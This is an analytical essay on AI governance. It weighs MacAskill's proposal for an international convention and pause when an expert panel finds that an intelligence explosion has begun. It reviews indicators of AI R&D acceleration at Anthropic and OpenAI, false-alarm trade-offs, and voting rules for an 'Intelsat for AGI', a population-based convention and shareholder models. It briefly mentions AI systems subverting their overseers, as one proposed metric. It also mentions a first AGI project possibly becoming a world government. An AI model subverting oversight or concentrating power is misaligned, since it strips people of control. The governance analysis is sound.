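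### Does it depend on the speed of progress?

A convention would be too slow for an intelligence explosion that took days, and ordinary politics might cope with one that took decades. MacAskill accepts that his plan is meant for speeds in between, where progress ramps up over several months or a few years, which he considers the most likely case. The 17-month scenario from Chan and colleagues falls within this range.

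Even at a medium speed, a late start would be harmful. Suppose the convention opens six weeks after the panel's finding. By Chan and colleagues' figures, software quality would go through a third of a doubling in those six weeks if the finding came just after full automation, and nearly two doublings if the panel waited until six had already happened.

MacAskill's remedy is for countries to agree beforehand that the pause begins as soon as the panel reports its finding. That would work, as long as the pause covered both the six weeks of preparation and the month of talks. It would then last about ten weeks, so the leading country would give up more than twice as much time as the plan requires.

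His reply about slow progress is less convincing. He sees no significant downside to calling a convention if AI advances more gradually, but the reader who commented on the forum described two. People waiting for an explosion that never came might neglect dangers that built up gradually. The panel might also declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. After such a false alarm, the leading companies would have lost a month's work, and governments would be less likely to respond to the next call. MacAskill partly answers the first worry by saying that the convention should not replace earlier conferences and treaties, but he has published no answer to the second.

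### Should one meeting handle everything?

MacAskill prefers a single convention to separate conventions of specialists on space, weapons and digital minds. He expects many of the issues to become urgent at about the same time, and he thinks treaties written separately might interfere with one another. For example, a treaty on the rights of digital beings that gave every copy of an AI system a vote could undermine a treaty to protect democracy. A general convention could also take up problems that no specialised one had been set up to handle.

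The claim about timing is the weakest of these. Luuk's work suggests that decisions about software and hacking would come well before decisions about physical technology, and rules for collecting deuterium from the oceans could surely be made later. Delegates would have about 22 working days to cover ten subjects, or roughly two days per subject.

The other two reasons are better, but they support a common agenda more than ten finished treaties. MacAskill's defence of a single meeting succeeds if delegates settle only the few matters that can't wait, check them against each other, and agree to postpone the rest. This is consistent with his own suggestion to delay moments of lock-in.

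### Why not regulate now?

MacAskill says the most compelling alternative to his plan is for governments to start writing rules for each of these problems now, instead of campaigning for a meeting that would delay the work. On this view, even minimal rules might be enough to discourage racing and the theft of model weights. He answers that governments that act now would lack better AI advice, clearer evidence and the support of people who do not yet take an intelligence explosion seriously. He also expects a planned convention to encourage early regulation, in the same way that much of the work on a new country's constitution often happens well before its constitutional convention meets.

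The answer works for problems that people will understand better later, such as what rights digital minds should have. It works less well where delay makes agreement harder. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill himself argues that power-sharing is such a case.

Enforcement may also get harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prohibit dangerous AI research and verify that it has stopped. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet. MacAskill has the advantage here because he is counting on political will to grow. Toby Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable but credible,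 and according to Wiblin's summary, he considers that reason enough to prepare now with a moratorium on superintelligence.

The two approaches are compatible, and MacAskill supports several early measures. In his 80,000 Hours interview he suggested that the US government require each leading company to have a constitution describing what its AI is meant to do, and to give the government strong evidence that the AI obeys it. He also wanted governments to track how much computing power exists. This would help a later convention, because delegates cannot check a pause if they do not know where the chips are. The objection is therefore a reason not to leave the whole agenda until the convention, rather than a reason not to hold one.

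### Do other countries get enough?

Under MacAskill's plan, a country could stop its own AI development for a month and still have no vote at the end. He is open to giving other countries more power, but decides against it because he thinks it would make the plan much less politically feasible.

This explains why MacAskill gives other countries so little, but it doesn't show that they would attend. China in particular would have to let others verify its pause, in return for a chance to comment on treaties that the US could write as it liked. MacAskill believes all sides would gain enough from cooperation to make attending worthwhile, but the gain for a country without a vote depends on American goodwill.

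The plan also does little to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, a danger that MacAskill takes seriously elsewhere. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he writes that much of the benefit of developing AGI jointly would come from making such a slide harder. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than they can. In that proposal, the United States would run the project from day to day, but other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Something similar could work for the convention. For example, the United States might control most of the agenda but need other members' consent to end the pause. Without a change of this kind, MacAskill's reply does not succeed.

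### Would leaders need to be told?

Another objection is that campaigning for a convention achieves nothing. If political leaders see the intelligence explosion coming, they will arrange talks without prompting, and if they don't, they will ignore the plan even after the panel has spoken.

MacAskill replies that advocates can make it more likely that leaders notice in time and respond well. This seems right, but events in 2026 suggest a better reply, which is that leaders can be aware of a problem for a long time without having a procedure for it. Presidents Trump and Xi have both noticed superintelligence and have set up a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither provides a way to decide whether development should stop.

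Scepticism might even make an early commitment easier to obtain. The forum reader pointed out that some countries might offer larger concessions if they thought they would never have to honour them. But a promise made for that reason would be easy to break, so it would help only if countries faced consequences for breaking it.

### Later versions

MacAskill describes his note as work in progress, part of a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, but he has not disowned the idea. Forethought introduces the convention as a plan that could make an international AGI project more likely and seems desirable in its own right. In the February interview he again favoured a convention, with a panel that might include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and perhaps some sceptics. He gave that interview two days after posting the note on the forum, so it is little evidence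 of how his view has changed since.

Others have proposed gatherings that would not wait for a trigger. In March 2024, *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* called for an open assembly of governments, modelled on the American convention of 1787. Five states had called for that convention at a meeting in Annapolis the year before, so a small group of willing countries could start the assembly in the same way. Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigned for the assembly, has since moved towards a treaty led by the United States and China. He argues that a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter without those two, and that Xi is unlikely to join one led by others. If he is right about Xi, China would probably not join MacAskill's American-led convention, which is a serious problem for that proposal.

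The Millennium Project (2025) wants the UN General Assembly to hold a session on AGI to discuss an early-warning observatory, an international system for certifying that AGI is secure, and a UN framework convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, covers the benefits and risks of AI and how to make globally legitimate decisions about it. MacAskill's convention is a meeting, whereas a framework convention is a treaty that sets out general commitments and leaves the details to later agreements. Countries could negotiate such a treaty now, at the usual speed, and include a duty to meet when a trigger occurs. That would give MacAskill's meeting a legal basis and make it less reliant on one government's promise.

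A more recent rival proposal would replace the short pause with a long slowdown. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes his "Plan A". The United States and China would agree to slow AI development, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Change would still be faster than at any time in history, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The two governments would have years to correct their mistakes, but they would have to maintain the agreement throughout, whereas MacAskill initially asks them for a month.

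## How would anyone know when to start?

MacAskill would have a panel of experts decide when to start, using statistics on AI and the economy as guidelines. The panel could therefore decide to start even if the statistics looked normal, or not to start even if they looked alarming.

His conditions for the right moment are partly political. The finding should come late enough for leaders to see the explosion coming, but early enough for other countries to still be able to put pressure on the leading one. Forethought's text gives refusing to supply essential equipment, threats to steal model weights and even threats of nuclear retaliation as examples of such pressure. No benchmark measures whether a Chinese threat still worries the US government, so better statistics alone cannot identify the right moment.

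### A formula or a panel

An automatic trigger could replace the panel. Governments would agree on a measure and a threshold, and the pause would start when the measure crossed the threshold. This would be fast, and there would be no panel to lobby on the day. But somebody would have to choose the measure years in advance, and a company that wanted to keep working could try to stay just below the threshold.

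Anthropic already applies a threshold of this sort to itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how the company's July policy defines "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its recent study of Anthropic.

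In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in a private version that its central estimate was just under two, but that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, though Cotra thinks it already has.

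So even a numerical threshold needed people to judge whether it had been met. METR published its review 16 weeks after 15 July, and until then the public had only Anthropic's view. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, 16 weeks would be enough for about three years of progress at today's pace.

When a dangerous outbreak occurs, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) calls an emergency committee of outside experts for advice on whether to declare an international emergency, and then decides. The committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day. Between the two meetings, WHO's count of confirmed cases rose from under 600 to nearly 8,000, partly because testing improved.

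An emergency can be declared without delay even when a committee is split. In July 2022, nine members of the WHO's emergency committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, but the director-general declared one on 23 July. MacAskill's panel would make the final decision itself, so it would need a voting rule for such cases, which he does not give.

The January 2020 committee also complained that it could only answer yes or no, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. This problem would be worse for an AI panel. Governments may ignore the recommendations that follow a WHO declaration, but a finding by MacAskill's panel would stop some of the most valuable work in the world.

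Combining the two methods looks better than using either alone. The panel could be required to meet and answer within a few days once a number reached a set level, so that nobody could delay a finding by not looking. The panel could then judge whether the number was misleading.

### What the indicators show

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that such a panel could use. They include how researchers divide their time, how companies divide their computing power, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if companies used AI for more of their high-stakes decisions while the AI's work contained more defects.

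Companies publish few of these figures regularly. The best-known public indicators measure AI's abilities or rely on what companies report about themselves. One of them, the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Indicator | Who measures it | Latest value | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
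| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March | Self-reported, with Anthropic's own models doing the rating |
| Research that AI can do under human direction | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, September 2026 | Self-reported |
| Time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | METR | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Has reached its ceiling |
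| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with the best score rising about 14 points a year | Leaves out models that companies keep to themselves |
| Anthropic's version of that index | Anthropic, with analysis by METR | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before | Outsiders cannot check the data |
| Productivity with AI | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews | 12 times as productive, on average | Self-reported |

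OpenAI announced in September that its systems had become an "automated research intern", the achievement in the second row. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

METR's time horizon used to be the easiest of these indicators to interpret. It doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months after 2024. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the measure can no longer show whether the trend has accelerated. Anthropic's tests of research ability have a similar problem. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum user discussing one of the company's system cards noted that all of these tests were close to saturation. An automatic trigger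 tied to either measure would fail at about the time people needed it.

Surveys have no maximum score, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Today's tools are much better than those of 2025, so the figure of 12 could be right, but a panel should not rely on it.

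Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because researchers who work 12 times faster don't produce progress 12 times faster. In Cotra's calculation, capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If each contributes half of today's growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total growth rate to double. If software contributes two-thirds, the required speed-up is 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

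Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour about 4 to 9 times. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so Cotra puts the figure at around 10 today. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5, while Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, or about 40. A true figure of 12 would mean that AI had at least doubled the pace of progress by Cotra's and Redwood's estimates, but it would fall well short by Anthropic's.

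Economic statistics, which MacAskill also wants the panel to consult, are further removed from the research. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, because it should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. He also found that AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Prices and revenue can change for many reasons, so they are more useful for checking another indicator than for deciding when to start a pause.

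### Has it begun?

The best evidence is a study METR published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

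The estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. An earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two*, suggested that the jump might be temporary because the model was unusually large, and that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its own benchmarks. METR has largely answered the point about size by finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

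A doubling is still a long way from an intelligence explosion. A company that doubles its pace may then hold steady, whereas in an explosion the pace would keep rising without more people or chips. An average over a year cannot distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted held-back data. On three of its four metrics, progress had sped up since 2023, but two straight lines fitted best, which means progress stepped up once to a new steady rate. The cause seems to have been the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

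Other evidence suggests that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for one. METR found that most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from people using AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

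All this is less reassuring than it would have been in the summer. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the case for a steady pace relies on public models alone and fails once Anthropic's unreleased ones are included. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An explosion has probably not begun, but a panel meeting today could not rule out that one is close.

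Experts' forecasts have also been too cautious recently. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has studied the question for years, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A panel would interpret current data, which is easier than forecasting, but *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

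### What companies would have to report

CSET notes that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues add that existing laws either do not properly cover AI that a company uses only internally or do not specify which indicators it must report. They want governments to consider requiring standardised reports, at least from the companies whose AI is best at research, on three subjects:

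- the likelihood of an explosion, including what limits progress and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour
- its onset, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains
- oversight, including how companies decide to use a new system more widely inside the company, and any incidents.

The companies would report to governments and outside auditors. For the most sensitive metrics, such as the use of computing power, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests confidential reports, which governments could combine into industry-wide totals. Companies would also need common definitions, because Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with a figure from OpenAI if the two count research tasks differently. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of tasks, modelled on the US government's database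 of occupations.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His second reason is serious, since publishing methods for acceleration would work against preventing an explosion. It supports having a panel that can see all the evidence and publish its conclusion. The panel should also keep METR's right to tell the public when a finding depends on redacted evidence.

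Reports would have to be quick as well. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks that delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR published a week after leaving Anthropic but had first spent eleven weeks there. A panel could not wait for an alarm to begin that work, so its staff would have to be inside the companies already.

### False alarms and misses

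How sure should the panel be? Suppose that an unnecessary pause costs c and that failing to pause before an explosion costs m. If the probability of an explosion is p, pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and carrying on has an expected cost of pm. A pause is therefore the better choice when

p > c/(c + m)

If a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for starting is a 1/51 (about 2%) probability of an explosion, so a panel that waited until an explosion was more likely than not would start far too late.

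Now suppose the probability that an explosion is coming is 20% before the panel meets. The panel raises the alarm in 80% of cases where an explosion is coming and in 10% of cases where it is not. Out of 100 such cases, 20 are real, and the panel catches 16 of them. It also raises 8 false alarms in the other 80, so 16 of its 24 alarms are right, or two in three.

The panel stays silent in 76 cases, and 4 of those are explosions, so the probability of an explosion after an all-clear is about 5%, still above the 2% threshold. Governments should therefore pause whatever the panel says, so they do not need the panel. Its answer matters only if a miss is between half as bad and 18 times as bad as a false alarm. For an all-clear to justify not pausing when a miss is fifty times as bad, the panel would have to catch about 93% of explosions. It could do this by raising the alarm more readily. If it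 caught 95% of explosions with a 30% false-alarm rate, more than half of its alarms would be wrong, but an all-clear would bring the probability of an explosion below the 2% threshold.

The calculation leaves out several things that raise the threshold. For example, it assumes that a pause averts the whole loss, but a month of talks may not do that. If a pause averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises from 2% to about 17%. This may be why MacAskill opposes a pause today but favours one later, when he expects people to use the time better.

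The example also treats the decision as a single event. If a panel met every month with a 10% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent, it would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without an explosion. Each false alarm would make governments more likely to ignore the next alarm, even a real one. But a panel that met monthly could also correct a miss after four weeks, which might be soon enough if the pace of progress had only doubled and too late if it had increased tenfold.

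The panel could report a probability and leave elected governments to set the threshold in advance. Experts on AI research have no special authority on how much lost progress a safer transition is worth, and publishing the threshold would make it harder for a government to change its mind when the moment came.

### If the explosion never comes, or the alarm comes too soon

The reader who commented on MacAskill's proposal worried about both possibilities. If the explosion never comes, governments might put off ordinary regulation while they wait for it. A panel that reported every quarter, even when it had nothing alarming to say, would reduce this danger, because the same data would also show slowly building risks. Governments could also set a date by which they would hold the convention even without an alarm.

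The best remedy for alarms that come too early is to make them less disruptive. WHO's committee wanted an intermediate level of alert, and the AI panel could have one. At a probability of 2%, say, companies would send data weekly, auditors would get full access and delegates would start to prepare. The pause would come at a higher level and end after a month unless the panel renewed it. False alarms would still happen, but these measures would limit the disruption enough for governments to take the next alarm seriously. Trial runs of the panel could show beforehand how often it was likely to be wrong.

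### Who would appoint the panel?

MacAskill does not say who would decide that the intelligence explosion has begun. The obvious candidate is the US government, which would make the promise to pause, but a president who opposes slowing down could appoint people who would never conclude that it had begun. The AI companies know the most, but they also have the most to lose. Many leading experts work for these companies or own shares in them, and a panel that excluded them all would understand the data less well.

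The leading company and its investors gain most from a late finding, because the company can keep working. METR's study appeared as Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale in history, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR said that the company's public report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. There is no evidence that the share sale influenced the report, and Anthropic itself invited METR in. But investors had billions of dollars at stake in a judgement that the company was making about itself. Companies that are behind have an interest in an early finding, because an early pause could help them catch up if they found a way around it.

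Health emergencies show that governments can cause delays too. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to WHO in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August. Internal emails later obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries. Secrecy also caused problems during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members confidential until the pandemic was over, and critics then criticized some members' ties to drug companies.

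A better arrangement would divide the appointments among the US government, scientific academies and the other countries that had agreed to pause. Members would serve fixed terms, give up any shares in AI companies and publish their votes. The default outcome matters at least as much as the panel's membership. If the pause began automatically whenever the panel missed its deadline or a company withheld data, nobody would gain by stalling.

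## Who should decide, and by what vote?

Once a panel has found that an intelligence explosion has begun, somebody has to decide what happens next. The published proposals include four ways to do this. Votes could go to states (weighted by what each contributes), to people (in proportion to population), or to the shareholders of the companies that build AI. Alternatively, one government could decide after consulting the others, which is how MacAskill's convention would probably work.

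International organisations already use almost every kind of voting rule. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists simple majorities in the UN General Assembly and various supermajorities in the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, sometimes with weighted votes, vetoes or separate chambers. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review, finds that requiring unanimity makes states more willing to join and comply but slows decisions.

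A bad voting rule could do far more damage here than in an organisation that makes loans. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If its AI soon became superintelligent, the project could automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. The project's board would control what the AI does, so it would be deciding much more than how to develop AI. This scenario would require an intelligence explosion that was fast, long and concentrated in one place, and they claim only that nobody can rule it out.

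### States, by weight

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project has the most detailed voting rules of the four. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Members would stop training the most capable systems on their own, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Unlike the convention, the project would last for years, but a convention could use the same voting rules.

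Forethought's text lists nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. So is Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China and Taiwan could both join later by buying equity, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

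Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of this is split equally between countries and half by population.
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, of whom only the countries could vote.

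Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

With 52%, the United States would decide every ordinary matter alone, and nothing could pass without it. MacAskill intends this because it makes decisions faster and the plan more acceptable in Washington. How much the rule for major decisions would restrain the United States depends on whose equity carries votes.

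| Who votes besides the nine founders | Total votes | US share | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing (10) and countries that bought the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| Only countries that bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Only countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
| Nobody | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If all the equity votes, the founders together hold a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If any other founder with more than a tiny stake refused, the United States would have to look for votes elsewhere. But if companies buy the whole 23% and that equity doesn't vote, the United States holds 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself.

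The same would be true at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. If countries in good standing can vote, other governments would have to buy just over 1% of the equity to deprive the United States of its two-thirds. If those countries cannot vote, other governments would have to buy more than 11%, or nearly half of what is for sale.

Until then, the founders' test is the only check on the United States, though a substantial one. A decision needs two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five others to agree. The Five Eyes countries would be one vote short, and the four chip-making countries could block a decision by voting against it together.

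### What the draft treaty leaves out

The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If companies bought everything on sale, the United States could set the AI's goals, release a model and amend the treaty without any other country's agreement. The omission is probably an oversight, because MacAskill says the special rule is meant to meaningfully constrain American power, but governments would be bound by the treaty rather than his summary of it.

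The draft also leaves several other points open:

- Whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Votes follow equity, which suggests that it does, but the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members have none.
- Whether equity without votes counts towards the total. If it does, the American share stays at 52% whatever companies buy. The United States would then need almost 15 of the 25 votes that other founders and countries in good standing would have between them.
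- Who decides to pause or resume training. The list of major decisions covers deployment but not training, so this might be an ordinary matter that the United States controls. A supermajority has to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which could settle some of it in advance.
- Who can change the amount of computing power (initially 10^27 operations) above which members need permission to train a model. This is not on the list either.

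The third gap is the most serious for a convention about an intelligence explosion, because delegates would first have to decide whether to continue training.

The original Intelsat had a more robust voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so the United States always needed some allies, no matter who else joined. A similar clause would fix most of the draft's problems.

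MacAskill and Hadshar want several governments to share control mainly to protect against dictatorship. In their simplified model, each leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders had to conspire to take over, the probability would fall to 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The same model also gives a probability for each version of the voting rule. With the founders' test, an American leader with such ambitions would need at least five like-minded partners among the other eight leaders, and the probability of a takeover would be about 0.2%. Without the test, and with two-thirds of the votes under American control, it would be 20%, about a hundred times higher.

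This calculation treats the leaders' ambitions as independent, but they may not be. Ebenezer Dukakis, who commented on the note, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, so one political movement could win power in several member countries at once. The true probability with the founders' test is therefore higher than 0.2%, but requiring six governments to agree would still be much safer than requiring one.

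### The interim clause

MacAskill intends the American majority to be temporary. The draft treaty's terms are interim and must be replaced by definitive ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would determine when AGI had arrived. MacAskill and Hadshar think people will design a better system once they have help from advanced AI and more time to think. The original Intelsat also began with interim terms, and its permanent ones capped the American vote at 40%.

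But an American government that disliked the new terms could block them with its 52%, and the draft does not say what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. Five years is also a long time after AGI, since at ten times today's pace it would bring fifty years of progress. By then, on MacAskill and Hadshar's own argument, the project might be governing the world. Controlling a satellite network never gave the United States that kind of power over the countries it was negotiating with.

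A better clause would reduce the American share automatically at the deadline unless the members had agreed otherwise. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate, and other countries would not need its consent to end the interim terms.

### People, by population

Finnveden's convention, which he sketched for Forethought, would distribute power in almost the opposite way, because its 1,000 seats would be allocated by population. Using UN estimates for 2025, India would get 178 seats, China 172 and the United States 42. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI would have about 93 seats between them, whereas they would own 67% of the equity in Intelsat for AGI. India would receive roughly 1% of that equity without paying for it, about half the average holding of the founders other than the United States.

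Each seat would represent about 8.2 million people. New Zealand, with just over 5 million, would get a seat only if the organisers rounded up, and dozens of smaller countries would have to share seats or have none.

MacAskill and Hadshar oppose one person, one vote in a lasting institution. After AGI, a country could multiply its population with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children, until it outvoted everyone else. They would instead fix each country's share of the votes in advance. Their worry hardly applies to Finnveden's convention, since the first round lasts only a year and could use population figures from before it began. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed shares would match populations less and less as those populations change.

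They also reject one country, one vote, because it favours small countries. A New Zealander would have 66 times as much voting power as an American. The founders' test in Intelsat for AGI has the same defect, but under it a small country can help to block a decision, not force one through.

### How approval voting works

Finnveden suggests approval voting, in which the option acceptable to the most members wins. Suppose his 1,000 members must choose between pausing AI development, slowing it through licensing, and leaving it unrestricted. As their first choice, 350 members want a pause, 250 want licensing, and 400 want no restrictions.

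With one vote each, members would leave AI development unrestricted, although 600 of them want to restrict it. If they could vote for as many options as they liked, all 350 supporters of a pause would also vote for licensing, as would 100 of those who prefer no restrictions. Nobody else would vote for a second option.

| | First choices | Approval votes | Approval votes if supporters of a pause vote only for a pause |
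|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Licensing | 250 | 700 | 350 |
| No restrictions | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Licensing wins easily with 700 votes. This suits a convention because most delegates can accept the result and need only one round of voting to reach it.

The last column shows how it can go wrong. Members decide which options to count as acceptable, and they can do so tactically. Supporters of a pause might withhold their votes from licensing because each one makes a pause less likely to win, hoping that supporters of licensing will back a pause instead. If supporters of licensing don't back a pause, AI development goes unrestricted, which is the outcome supporters of a pause wanted least. A trial vote, with results published before the final one, would give them a chance to notice this risk, but it would also give everyone better information for voting tactically.

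Approval voting can also defeat the favourite of a majority. If 600 members prefer a pause but would also accept licensing, and the other 400 accept only licensing, licensing wins by 1,000 votes to 600. That result would be terrible if licensing were too weak to prevent a disaster that a pause would have prevented, even though many people would call it a good compromise. The 600 cannot show on the ballot how much the difference matters to them. Delegates could reduce this risk by using approval voting to narrow the options to two, then choosing between them by majority vote.

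Neither voting method would make the result enforceable. The United States and China would have 214 seats between them, so an option could win 786 votes even if all their members opposed it, and those two countries would then have to carry it out.

### Shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes letting companies keep building AI while allowing people and governments worldwide, including rival powers such as China, to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell. There could be one leading company or several. Bostrom intends this mainly for the period before superintelligence arrives.

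*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary from October 2025, gives his main arguments. Courts and investors already know how property rights work, whereas a new international body would be untested. AI companies and the US government would lose little, so they might agree. By the summary's estimate, the arrangement could be running within months, while an Intelsat for AGI would take years.

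Bostrom also claims that it would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). A project owned equally by all Americans and only by them would score about 0.96 across the world's population. Global wealth scores about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

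This comparison is too favorable to shareholders. It uses shares in general, but founders and early investors hold large stakes in the leading AI companies, and spreading that ownership across the world would take a long time. Votes can also be more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 999,000 shares with one vote each and 1,000 shares with 1,000 votes each, the owners of the second group would have 0.1% of the shares and just over half of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but the model doesn't guarantee this. Owning shares in Anthropic also wouldn't necessarily bring a proportional say in how the company is run, since an independent trust appoints members of its board.

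Bostrom's best argument is that a company project has more checks on power than a government project. In the discussion of his paper, he describes a "dual veto": the company can refuse to build or release a system it considers too dangerous, and the host government can forbid the company from building or releasing it. In a government project, only the government has to agree. However, the company and the government would usually be in the same country, and foreign shareholders could not stop the US government from restricting what the company sold abroad.

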